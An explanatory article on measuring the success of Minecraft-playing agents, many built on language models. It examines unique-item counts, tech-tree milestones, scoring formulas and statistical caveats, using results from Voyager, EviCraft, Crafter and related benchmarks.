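# Unique-item counts and tech-tree milestones as measures of success for open-world agents

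## Minecraft, its items and the language-model agents that play it

Minecraft is a video game about gathering materials and making things from them. The Swedish company Mojang released it in 2011, and it has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. A player moves through a world of cubic blocks (earth, stone, wood, ore, water, lava), breaks blocks to pick them up, and places them elsewhere or turns them into tools. The game generates a different landscape for each world, so a player does not know at the start where the ore is.

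AI researchers use Minecraft to test agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a long series of actions. Since 2023, many of these agents have relied on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers often score the agents by how many kinds of item they obtain and how advanced their tools become.

### Survival play

Most of this research uses survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing and has to gather or make every item. In creative mode, almost every item is available from the start, so an item count would mean little. Gathering means breaking blocks, killing animals or picking things up. Crafting combines items by fixed recipes. For example, four planks make a crafting table, which gives the player a larger grid for more complex recipes. Smelting uses a furnace and fuel to turn one material into another, such as iron ore into an iron ingot. The player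 carries items in an inventory of 36 slots, with a few more for armour and the second hand.

The player also has to stay alive. Monsters appear at night and in caves, and falls, lava and starvation do damage. A player who dies drops all carried items on the spot, reappears at the starting point or at a bed, and has five minutes to recover them before they vanish.

Portals lead to two other worlds. The player enters the Nether, an underworld full of lava, through a portal framed with obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava. Fortresses there hold blazes, monsters whose rods the player grinds into powder and combines with ender pearls to make eyes of ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a second portal that leads to the End, home of the Ender Dragon. When the dragon dies, the credits roll, and then the player returns to the original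 world and the game continues.

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) notes that Minecraft has no predefined end goal and no fixed storyline, so even defeating the dragon is optional. Researchers can measure success in chess by who wins and in an arcade game by the points it displays, but Minecraft has no equivalent. It does award experience points, but players spend them on enchanting their gear. It has also had optional achievements. The Minecraft Wiki reproduces an old list of 34, in which collecting wood comes before building a workbench and the workbench comes before the first pickaxe. However, a player who ignores the list and builds a cathedral has not played badly. Anyone who wants to compare two agents therefore has to decide what to count, and that decision depends on an opinion about what playing well means.

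### From a log to a diamond

One popular set of milestones follows the order in which Minecraft's tools depend on each other. A player can fell a tree by hand but needs a pickaxe to collect stone, which is why *Taking Inventory*, a series on the game's official website, describes the pickaxe as often the first tool people make. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. This order is the tech tree, and its tiers are wood, stone, iron and diamond.

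*VistaWise* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent, divides the progression from log to diamond into twelve items. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) uses the same twelve and gives its learning agent one point of reward for each. The table below adds the quantity of each item a player needs to get just one diamond.

| Item | How the player gets it | Quantity for one diamond |
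|---|---|---|
| Log | Chop a tree by hand | 4, with wood as the fuel |
| Plank | Craft; one log gives four | 11, plus fuel |
| Stick | Craft; two planks give four | 6 |
| Crafting table | Craft from 4 planks | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from 3 planks and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | 11 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from 3 cobblestone and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Furnace | Craft from 8 cobblestone | 1 |
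| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 3 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from 3 ingots and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with the iron pickaxe | 1 |

Most of the recipe quantities appear in the example plans of *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023), an early planning agent, and the three pieces of iron ore come from a plan in *Optimus-2* (2025). The chain needs no coal because planks can fuel the furnace, as they do in a plan in *OmniJARVIS* (2024). Newer versions of the game yield "raw iron" instead of a block of ore, which changes only the name of that item.

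These twelve types, counting the diamond itself, make up the prerequisite set for a diamond. A goal's prerequisite set is the smallest set of item types that the game's rules require for it. The set doesn't include quantities, so an agent can hold every type a recipe calls for and still have too few items to craft it. In an example from *BAR* (2025), the agent mines two logs and turns them into eight planks, then uses two planks for sticks and four for a crafting table. It has two planks left, but a wooden pickaxe takes three, so it has to go back for another log.

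The set also assumes that an agent gathers and crafts its items, but there are other ways to get them. According to the Minecraft Wiki, some villagers sell an enchanted iron pickaxe for 7 to 22 emeralds. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, also allows for agents that skip a step by taking items from village chests. Under a literal reading of the rules, then, an agent needs far fewer than twelve types. In practice, though, agents rarely skip the diamond itself, at least. Of 600 runs with six language models, Yi and colleagues found one that counted as reaching the diamond stage without the agent ever holding a diamond.

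Items further along the chain take human players longer to obtain. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that proficient players take a median of about 50 seconds to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to reach stone tools. Diamond tools, one step past the first diamond, take them more than 20 minutes.

### How a language model plays

Some agents play as people do, from the picture on the screen with a mouse and keyboard, so even simple tasks take many actions. In Baker and colleagues' setup, an agent already facing a tree has to repeat the attack action 60 times in a row to get one log. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

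The agents most relevant here play Minecraft by writing code instead of pressing keys. Language models read and write text, including code, so researchers have them play this way. Their code controls the player through Mineflayer, an open-source library that provides the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and can carry out basic actions such as walking to a point, digging a block, crafting an item or attacking.

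Each turn begins with a written description. In Voyager, the agent that Wang and colleagues built, a full description lists the inventory, equipment, nearby blocks and creatures, type of terrain, time of day, health, hunger and position. One sample inventory in their paper includes a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, seven planks, four pieces of raw iron and a lump of coal. By the recipes above, this is everything needed to make an iron pickaxe. The model would write a short program that smelts three pieces of iron, makes sticks from two planks and crafts the pickaxe. Mineflayer runs the program, and the model receives text reporting the player's new state, an error in the code, or a message such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". The model then uses this text to write its next program.

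One line of such a program can trigger many actions in the game. Yi and colleagues point out that an instruction to mine diamond ore starts a ready-made routine, which picks a matching block from the game's data and walks the player to it. The resulting score therefore reflects the model and its tools together.

Voyager, which set the pattern for this way of playing, has three main parts, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The first, the automatic curriculum, proposes the next task by prompting the model with the agent's current state and its record of completed and failed tasks. In the second, the model writes code for the task and revises it based on the results of running it. Each round of querying the model for code and running it is a prompting iteration, which Voyager uses as its unit of time. After each round, a separate instance of GPT-4 performs self-verification, checking from the task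 and the agent's state whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, suggesting what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent drops the task and the curriculum proposes another, though the agent may return to the old one later. The third part, the skill library, stores each successful program under a numerical summary of its description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs, which the model can call inside new code, so a routine for making sticks can later be used in one for making a shovel. The model's parameters never change, so everything the agent learns is in the stored programs and the task record.

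By late 2026, agents that play Minecraft through code had progressed beyond obtaining a diamond and completed the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents killing the Ender Dragon in a randomly generated world.

### Four measures, and two reasons for a high score

Wang and colleagues evaluated Voyager in four ways, and later work uses similar measures. The unique-item count, which measures breadth, is the number of different item types an agent has held at any time in a run, regardless of quantity or use. To measure depth, researchers record when the agent reaches milestones, which are fixed points in the tech tree such as the first iron pickaxe. The third measure is the distance the agent travels or the area of the map it covers. The fourth is how many of its assigned tasks it solves, such as making a compass from scratch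 in a new world.

An agent can do well on these measures because it is competent or because it is acquisitive. Competence is the ability to reach a given goal reliably and efficiently. For example, an agent that finds a diamond in nine worlds out of ten, without dying repeatedly on the way, is competent at finding diamonds. Acquisitiveness is a tendency to gather more than the goal needs, beyond a sensible reserve. That reserve can include a spare tool and some food, even though no recipe for a diamond lists them, because pickaxes wear out and the player gets hungry. Acquisitiveness here describes an agent's behavior and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

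The unique-item count rises both with skill and with the variety of easy items an agent collects. An agent that takes the ordinary route to a diamond will collect at least twelve types of item, and one that never smelts iron will not collect them all, so up to a point a higher count reflects skill. Skill can raise the count further, since iron ingots are also used to make buckets, shears and armour that a weaker agent cannot make. But flowers and every colour of dye count too, and Yi and colleagues score oak planks and birch planks as different types.

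An agent can collect many different items while making very little progress through the tech tree. Baker and colleagues trained a base model to imitate videos of people playing, and it had no particular goal. It picked flowers and made dyes from them, ate berries and mushrooms, and took rare items from chests in villages. Most of those finds would have raised a unique-item count, but the model could not get past the crafting table in the tech tree.

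Voyager's item count is harder to interpret because Voyager could also make iron tools. It obtained 63 distinct items, about five times the length of the diamond chain, and readers cannot tell from the count alone whether the other fifty or so were steps towards a goal or just additional items.

Whether a high count of unique items shows competence or acquisitiveness depends on the agent's goal. Yi and colleagues include a task to obtain as many different item types as possible, and no amount of variety is excessive for an agent with that instruction. If the same agent had to fetch one diamond, a collection of dyes would be surplus, which here means anything acquired beyond the prerequisite items, the necessary quantities and a sensible reserve. An agent can have a surplus only if some finite collection would satisfy its goal. Voyager's overall goal was to discover as many diverse things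 as possible, and a competent agent and an acquisitive one would behave in much the same way under a goal like that.

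## Counting distinct items

Voyager's count of 63 distinct items is cumulative over a whole run. The agent could not have held them all at once, because a Minecraft player has only 41 inventory slots, including those for armour and the second hand, and each slot holds a single type of item. To credit an agent with more than 41 types, researchers have to record every type it has held since the run began.

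### The formula

Yi and colleagues give an exact definition of this count for EviCraft. Their scoring program checks the agent's slots every 20 game ticks, which is once a second, and again whenever the agent finishes an action. If Iₖ is the set of item types the agent holds at check k, and τₖ is the time of that check, the agent's breadth at time τ is

D(τ) = | ⋃ Iₖ |, for all checks k with τₖ ≤ τ

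The symbol ⋃ stands for the union of the sets, which contains each item type once even if it appears in several sets, and the vertical bars give the number of types in the union. Suppose an agent holds only logs at the first check. By the second check it has turned them all into planks and sticks, and by the third it has used up the planks on a crafting table. It now holds two types of item, sticks and a crafting table, but its breadth is four because logs and planks still count.

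The final total does not show how quickly the agent got there, so Yi and colleagues also average the breadth over the length of the run, T:

D̄ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ D(τ) dτ

Suppose two agents each run for two hours. One obtains 40 item types after half an hour, the other obtains the same 40 after an hour and a half, and neither obtains any more. Both finish with a breadth of 40, but their time averages are 30 and 10, because the first agent has its 40 types for three quarters of the run and the second for one quarter.

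### What raises the count

An agent's first block of cobblestone adds one to its count of distinct items, and further blocks add nothing. More of a material therefore helps only if the agent needs it to craft new types of item. A full set of iron armour, for example, takes 24 ingots and adds four types. A new type raises the score even if the agent has no use for it.

A count of distinct items gives every type of item the same weight. Wang and colleagues published the items that Voyager and three other methods collected in twelve trials in total. Dirt is the only item on all twelve lists and diamond appears on one, yet each adds one to the count. Researchers could weight items by rarity or difficulty instead, but they would then have to justify the weights.

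Breadth never falls during a run. An agent keeps the credit for bread it has eaten, planks it has made into a boat, and everything it dropped when it died. This is an advantage over counting the final inventory, which would penalise an agent for using things up. It also means that an agent that dies ten times can finish with the same breadth as one that never dies, if it does not lose too much time by dying.

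The count also doesn't depend on what the agent does with an item, so a clock adds one even if the agent never looks at it, and a wall adds nothing beyond the blocks that went into it. This limit was a problem for Smyth and Suglia (2025), who gave Voyager screenshots in *VoyagerVision* so that it could build. They kept the unique-item count for their tests of resource gathering so that they could compare their results directly with those of Wang and colleagues. For the building test, they instead counted distinct structures, such as poles, walls and staircases. Their agent completed an average of 2.75 in 50 prompting iterations.

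Other researchers have kept the item count and added other measures. In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) score free exploration by the number of distinct items, the total number of items crafted, the distance travelled, and the recipes and advancements (the game's built-in achievements) that the agent unlocks. Crafting four hundred slabs instead of four raises the total but not the number of distinct items.

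### Voyager's item lists

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations. No agent based on a language model worked in Minecraft without modification at the time, so they adapted three general designs for comparison. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Reflexion adds a step in which the model criticises its own attempts. AutoGPT, a popular program for automating tasks, splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. The appendix to the paper names every item from every trial, and counting the names gives these totals:

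| Method | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 62.7 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

The preprint's best-known claim is that Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many unique items as earlier methods. The comparison must be with AutoGPT, since the ratio to either of the others would be far higher. Voyager's lists total 188 entries and AutoGPT's total 58, a ratio of 3.24. The 3.3 may come from rounding the two averages to 63 and 19 before dividing. Wang and colleagues give 3.1 in the abstract of the journal version, without explaining the change.

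With three trials per method, the second digit of the ratio between Voyager's and AutoGPT's item counts hardly matters. Voyager's worst trial produced 2.3 times as many items as AutoGPT's best, and Voyager's best produced 6.1 times as many as AutoGPT's worst. Voyager clearly leads, since it was ahead in every pairing, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Voyager's three totals are close, but the items it collected differed considerably between trials. The three lists contain 105 types in total, of which only 30 appear in all three. Those 30 include basic wood, stone and iron equipment, along with materials an agent can dig up almost anywhere, such as dirt, gravel and granite. Much of the rest depended on where the agent went. In the first trial, Voyager crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle, and its list includes cactus, bamboo and scaffolding, which players make from bamboo. In the second,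 it crossed snowy plains and collected a snowball.

The lists also show how a single ability can add many types. Once an agent can smelt iron, each iron item takes only another recipe and more ore. In its first trial, Voyager made eleven things with iron ingots: four pieces of armour, a sword, a pickaxe, a shovel, an axe, shears, a bucket and a shield. AutoGPT never made more than two such items in one trial. In their second trials, AutoGPT reached 22 types and Voyager 58, but both lists include an iron pickaxe and neither includes a diamond, so Voyager's lead of 36 types came from a wider range of items at the same level of the tech tree.

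### Merging the variants

Each kind of wood and colour of dye counts separately, so an agent that has learned to make oak planks can raise its count by making birch planks the same way. Voyager's lists let readers work out how much of its lead came from such variants.

In the first trial, Voyager held logs and planks of both oak and acacia. Treating each pair as one type lowers the total from 63 to 61. The second trial's list has only spruce wood, so its total stays at 58. The third has three kinds of plank, two kinds of log and two colours of wool, so its total falls from 67 to 63. AutoGPT never held two variants of the same item in one trial, so its totals do not change. Voyager's sum drops from 188 to 182, and the ratio from 3.24 to 3.14. The new ratio rounds to the journal's 3.1, though this may well be a coincidence.

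A stricter rule that also merges raw with cooked food lowers Voyager's sum to 173 and the ratio to just under 3. Voyager cooked three kinds of meat or fish in every trial and had the raw version of each, whereas AutoGPT cooked nothing. But cooking takes fuel and a furnace, so this merge hides a skill that AutoGPT did not show, whereas merging oak with birch mostly removes repetition. Under either rule, Voyager's lead over AutoGPT does not depend on counting variants separately.

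### EviCraft's larger experiment

EviCraft provides many more runs than Voyager's three. Yi and colleagues set two tasks in survival mode. In Survival, the agent advances as far as it can towards opening the portal to the End, and its score depends on the furthest of 22 milestones it reaches. In Discovery, the agent obtains as many item types as it can and is scored on breadth. Six language models attempted both tasks in ten worlds, with five repetitions in each world.

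The design rules out several other explanations for a difference between models. All six models had the same prompts and tools. Every repetition in a world began from the same saved copy with an empty inventory, so no model had an easier start. Survival runs lasted one hour of game time and Discovery runs lasted two. The game paused while a model worked out its next step, so slower models lost no game time.

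Yi and colleagues ran each combination under two conditions. In the perception-limited condition, the agent and its tools have information about a block only if the agent has had it in line of sight, up to 64 blocks away, or has revealed it through its own actions. They lose this information after 20 seconds unless the agent sees the block again. In the other condition, the tools can also find blocks that the agent has never seen, which raised breadth for five of the six models. The table gives the perception-limited results for Discovery, averaged over 50 runs per model. "Gathered" items come from blocks, creatures or loot, and "made" items need a recipe or the use of a tool.

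| Model | Breadth after two hours | Time average | Breadth with variants merged | Gathered | Made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 136.8 | 82.0 | 116.9 | 41.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 118.7 | 81.9 | 105.5 | 30.5 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 93.8 | 64.1 | 82.4 | 29.8 | 64.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 69.0 | 45.8 | 64.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 26.7 |
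| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.4 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 3.6 |

The two breadth measures can show different gaps between models on the same runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 18 types ahead of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, but their time averages are almost equal. DeepSeek must therefore have been ahead for part of the run before Kimi overtook it. Stopping the runs earlier could have reversed the ranking.

Merging wood and colour variants lowers every total, by about two types for the weakest model and 20 for the strongest. The six models stay in the same order under both conditions, and the five that did better with the extra information still do. The high scorers, DeepSeek and Kimi, lose 11 and 15 percent of their totals, compared with 3 percent for Voyager. One possible reason is that EviCraft's instructions tell the agent that oak planks and birch planks count separately. EviCraft's runs were probably longer too,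 which gives an agent time to go back for another kind of wood.

The last two columns show that the four models in the middle of the table differ much more in what they made than in what they gathered. They gathered between 27.7 and 30.6 types but made between 26.7 and 88.1. DeepSeek leads GLM 5.3 Flash by about 50 types, and Yi and colleagues trace 48 of these to items made from materials on the surface, such as wooden and stone slabs, stairs, and dyes from flowers. Merging narrows that gap by only about eight types. The rule covers only wood and dye, so an andesite slab and a stone-brick slab still count as two types.

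GLM held a diamond in 20 percent of its Discovery runs, and DeepSeek held one in 2 percent. DeepSeek played better at the task of obtaining as many item types as possible, since crafting different slabs and stairs adds types quickly. But comparing the number of types each model obtained would have misled someone who wanted to know which was more likely to get a diamond.

### Counts across many runs and many agents

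Some published item counts that look like measures of breadth combine the results of several runs or several agents. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at about the same time as Voyager, made each of 262 items a separate task and recorded how often its agent succeeded at each one. Its headline measure, coverage, is the number of items the agent obtained at least once, which was all 262. By the paper's count, the agent that Baker and colleagues trained from videos had reached 15 items, and DreamerV3, which learns by trial and error, had reached 13. The planning agent from *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* had reached 69.

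Coverage gives higher counts than breadth. Average breadth equals the sum, over all item types, of the share of runs in which the agent obtained that type. An item obtained in one run out of 50 therefore adds 0.02 to average breadth but a full point to coverage. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek held 454 types at least once across all its Discovery runs, while an average run produced 119 or 133, depending on the condition. Voyager's figures are 105 for coverage and 63 for average breadth. Comparing Zhu and colleagues' 262 with Voyager's 63 would therefore compare coverage with breadth.

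The total of 262 also depends on what Zhu and colleagues left out. They excluded the Nether and the End, along with items that a player can get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests, finding special structures or using a tool with a particular enchantment. Their comparison with earlier agents is also flawed, because Baker and colleagues' agent and DreamerV3 had learned to find diamonds and, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, could not easily be directed to collect anything else. Those agents' totals of 15 and 13 are close to the twelve item types in the diamond chain, which is about what one would expect if they followed that chain and did little else.

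The company Altera pooled items across agents rather than runs. In *Project Sid* (2024), its report on simulated societies, 25 agents started with nothing, too far apart to meet, and were told to explore and gather items. After half an hour they had an average of 17 item types each. Some had fewer than five, and the best had 30 to 40, which Altera compares to a human player with some experience. Most of the variation came from where the agents started. Some started in forests full of resources, while others started in caves and had to find a way out before they could do much else. EviCraft uses matched worlds to deal with this kind of luck.

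Altera then ran 49 agents for four hours and counted the item types that at least one agent had obtained. The total levelled off at about 320, roughly a third of the thousand or so items in the game. That is more than the 262 items that Zhu and colleagues describe as the complete technology tree of the ordinary world, so a percentage of "all items" means little without a list of the items counted.

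The best individual agents in the simulation collected more than 70 types, above Voyager's average, but *Project Sid* warns against a direct comparison. Voyager received information about more of the blocks around it and kept its whole inventory when it died, and Wang and colleagues measured its progress in prompting iterations instead of time.

### The case for breadth

The main argument for counting items is that an agent needs many skills to obtain many items. Zhu and colleagues point out that getting a diamond involves less than 5 percent of the game's item types, which is consistent with twelve out of 262. An agent can be very good at that sequence and unable to do anything else. Zhu and colleagues compare obtaining every item to mastering many disciplines. *Project Sid* adds that new items become progressively harder to get because later ones depend on tools and materials that the agent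 must obtain first.

Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's automatic curriculum with one that picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in other runs. The item count fell by 93 percent, because many tasks were too hard for an agent that had not yet done the ones before them. The count also depends on the language model. Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many types of item with GPT-4 writing the code as with the weaker GPT-3.5.

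The argument is weaker for comparisons between agents that already have the basic skills. Voyager's eleven iron items do not represent eleven separate abilities, and most of DeepSeek's lead over GLM came from crafting with common materials. Knowing the recipes and working through them systematically is also a skill, but a narrower one than the comparison with many disciplines suggests. An increase from 5 item types to 60 almost certainly means that an agent can do more, while an increase from 69 to 119 may mean mostly that it crafts more of what it could already reach.

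Breadth is also easy to measure, because a program can compute it from the inventory alone, without a judge. Two researchers who use the same list of names will get the same number. Other kinds of success are harder to establish. In Smyth and Suglia's building tests, the language model that checked the agent's work marked 20 of 50 attempts as successes, but they found 18 when they inspected the results themselves. An item count avoids such errors, although someone still has to decide which items belong on the list and whether birch planks count as a new item.

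Finally, the count leaves room for agents to improve, and it can separate models that score similarly on other measures. In EviCraft's perception-limited condition, the three mid-sized models (DeepSeek, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM) finished within 3.2 points of each other on the 300-point Survival scale, too close to rank. Their unique-item counts ranged from 69.0 to 118.7, and every pair differed by more than chance would explain. How much room remains depends on the list and on how researchers combine results across runs. Zhu and colleagues' agent completed their list of 262 items in the same paper that introduced the list. In EviCraft, agents collectively held 553 item types, about four times as many as the best model obtained in an average perception-limited run.

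## Depth in the tech tree

Depth is how far an agent gets along the chain from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Collecting flowers and dyes raises an agent's item count but not its depth. Researchers have scored depth by the highest tier an agent reaches, how long it takes to reach each tier, points attached to milestones, and how often it reaches each milestone over many runs. These scores can lead to quite different assessments of the same runs.

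The diamond became a popular target because many steps lead up to it. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind explains that an agent has to explore very deeply to get through a long chain of milestones. Hafner's team trained the agent Dreamer with one point of reward for each of twelve steps on the way to a diamond. Even with these rewards, Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find one.

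### Voyager's times to each tier

Wang and colleagues recorded how many prompting iterations each method took to make its first tool of each material. Their table gives the average and spread of these counts, along with the number of trials in which the method succeeded. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool.

| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) | Never |
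| Voyager without its skill library | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | Never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The preprint's claim that Voyager unlocks milestones "up to 15.3× faster" comes from the easiest milestone, in the first column, where 92 divided by 6 is 15.3. The same division gives 8.5 for stone tools and 6.4 for iron tools.

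Three trials are too few to support a ratio as exact as 15.3. AutoGPT averaged 92 iterations with a spread of 72, so its quickest trial took about 50 iterations or fewer and its slowest more than 130. Voyager was much faster on average, but a fourth AutoGPT trial could easily have moved the ratio by several points in either direction.

The three ratios also depend on one another, because every time in the table is counted from the start of the trial. Most of AutoGPT's delay came before it made its first tool. On average, it made its first stone tool two iterations after its first wooden one, while Voyager took five. Getting from the first wooden tool to the first iron one took AutoGPT 43 iterations and Voyager 15, a ratio of 2.9.

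AutoGPT's goal may explain part of that delay. Wang and colleagues told it to explore the world and get as many items as possible, without mentioning tools. Its item list from one trial includes feathers, leather, three kinds of meat, planks, sticks and a crafting table, but no pickaxe.

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three trials with its skill library and in none of three without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool was a sword, and that trial's item list contains no diamond pickaxe. Either tool meets the milestone, but only the pickaxe can mine obsidian, the material for a portal to the Nether.

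### AutoGPT's missing tools

Wang and colleagues credit AutoGPT with wooden, stone and iron tools in all three trials. Two of its item lists include a pickaxe of each material, but the list from the first trial has eleven entries and no tools.

In the table, the three trials average 135 prompting iterations to produce an iron tool, with a standard deviation of 103. These figures are inconsistent with the limit of 160 iterations per trial. Under that limit, the most widely spread set of three numbers that averages 135 is 85, 160 and 160, which has a standard deviation of only 43. For both the reported average and standard deviation to be right, at least one trial must have taken more than 190 iterations.

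So one AutoGPT run may have continued past the limit and made its tools after the item list ends. The figures for wood and stone would allow this, since the first tool could have come shortly after iteration 160. But Wang and colleagues do not mention such a run. The mismatch could also come from a mistake in the list, or from separate trials for the two measurements.

If the late run did happen, applying the limit strictly would give AutoGPT two successes in three trials. Its average time to a wooden tool in those two would be between 40 and 58 iterations, and Voyager's advantage would fall to between 7 and 10 times. AutoGPT would look faster because its worst trial no longer counted. Any average that covers only successful runs has this problem, so readers need the success rate next to it.

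EviCraft, by Yi and colleagues, addresses both problems. It times each milestone from when the agent reached the previous one, which removes earlier delays. It also uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that counts a run ending without the milestone as evidence that the milestone takes at least that long. In the perception-limited condition, Kimi K3.1 Pro had an estimated 73 percent chance of reaching the diamond within about 33 minutes of game time after the iron pickaxe. The estimates for the three mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, are 28, 42 and 31 percent.

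### Points for the furthest milestone

In EviCraft's Survival task, Yi and colleagues assign points to 22 milestones, from the first log to an active portal to the End.

| Phase | Milestones and points |
|---|---|
| Basic resources | Log 10, planks 20, crafting table 30, wooden pickaxe 40, cobblestone 50, furnace 60, stone pickaxe 70 |
| Underground resources | Raw iron 90, iron ingot 100, iron pickaxe 130, diamond 150, diamond pickaxe 170, obsidian 180 |
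| Nether | Portal frame 190, active portal 200, entering the Nether 210, entering a fortress 230, blaze rod 250, blaze powder 260 |
| End | Eye of ender 280, End portal frame 290, active End portal 300 |

If milestone j is worth vⱼ points and the agent first reaches it at time τⱼ, the score at time τ is

S(τ) = max({0} ∪ {vⱼ : τⱼ ≤ τ})

An agent's score is the point value of its furthest milestone, not the sum of the points for every milestone it reached. An agent whose furthest milestone is the iron pickaxe scores 130, even if it skipped an earlier milestone or later loses the pickaxe.

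A second version also rewards speed by averaging the score over the length of the run, T, and dividing by the maximum of 300:

(1 / 300T) ∫₀ᵀ S(τ) dτ

Suppose two agents each play for an hour. Both have a stone pickaxe after 10 minutes and a diamond after 50, but one makes its iron pickaxe after 20 minutes and the other after 40. If we count only these three milestones, both agents finish with 150 points, but the first has a time-integrated score of 0.34 and the second 0.27.

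A model's average score is the sum, over all milestones, of the points each milestone adds over the previous one, multiplied by the share of runs that got at least that far. An iron pickaxe adds 30 points over an iron ingot, and a diamond adds only 20 over the pickaxe, although the diamond is much harder to reach. In the perception-limited condition, the three mid-sized models reached the iron pickaxe in 82 to 92 percent of runs and the diamond in 32 to 40 percent.

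Changing the points given for each milestone could change which of two models scores higher. DeepSeek reached the iron pickaxe in 92 percent of its runs and the diamond in 32 percent, while Qwen 3.8 Flash reached them in 82 and 40 percent. DeepSeek's average score is 1.8 points higher. If the diamond step were worth 50 points instead of 20, and every later milestone moved up to match, Qwen would lead by 0.6 points. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two models, but nothing in the game makes 20 a better choice than 50. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the point values are a design choice, and they also report the share of runs that reach each milestone.

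A later milestone can also be easier than an earlier one. Yi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek on single stages of the chain, supplying the items it would need from earlier stages. It made an iron pickaxe in 15 of 30 attempts. When given enough obsidian, it built a portal and entered the Nether in 28 of 30 attempts, though it was allowed only half as much time. Entering the Nether is worth 210 points and the iron pickaxe 130, so the points reflect a milestone's place in the sequence more than its difficulty.

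Other benchmarks weight whole stages or kinds of play. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, late-stage accomplishments count three times as much as entry-level discoveries, so that early foraging cannot outweigh them. The overall score then combines survival, combat, building and crafting, with weights of 0.35 for combat and 0.30 for crafting. An agent that never fights can therefore get at most 65 percent of the maximum. The score thus depends on a judgment, which may be reasonable, about what matters in the game.

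### How much a rare success counts

An average over runs gives little credit to an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, proposed a score that gives it more. The paper introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, for testing agents that learn by trial and error. Crafter has 22 achievements, including collecting wood, eating a cow and making an iron pickaxe. If sᵢ is the percentage of games in which an agent unlocks achievement i at least once, its score is

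S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

The score is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to proportional changes than to absolute ones. Adding 1 to each rate before taking the logarithm prevents a single zero from making the whole score zero.

Hafner argues that collecting a diamond in 1 percent of games instead of none is a meaningful improvement, while collecting wood in 95 percent instead of 90 is not. The diamond improvement raises a score of 10 by 0.35, and the wood improvement raises it by 0.03. If the score were an ordinary average of the 22 success rates, the wood improvement would count for more, adding 0.23 compared with 0.05 for the diamond.

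The table compares three ways of scoring an agent that always makes an iron pickaxe but finds diamonds at different rates. In the Crafter row, the starting score is 10 and only the diamond rate changes.

| Scoring rule | No diamonds | A diamond in 1 run of 100 | A diamond in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tier in any run | Iron | Diamond | Diamond |
| EviCraft points, averaged over runs | 130 | 130.2 | 150 |
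| Crafter score | 10 | 10.35 | 12.57 |

The single diamond scores a hundredth as much as a diamond in every run would under EviCraft's rule, and about a seventh as much under Crafter's. If researchers report only the highest tier reached, it gets full credit. This is how Voyager, with one diamond tool, became the only method in its comparison to unlock the diamond level.

Hafner's score suits learning agents, since an agent may later learn to repeat a first success regularly. It is less suitable for measuring competence, which includes reliability. An agent that finds a diamond in only one game out of a hundred is of little use to someone who needs a diamond, and the plain success rate reflects this unreliability better.

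The choice of average also affects how far behind an agent appears to be. DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, scored 10.0 on Crafter, while five expert human players scored 50.5, about five times as much. A plain average of the published success rates gives roughly 36 percent for DreamerV2 and 63 percent for the humans. The geometric mean widens the gap because DreamerV2 almost never completed several achievements, including making anything from iron.

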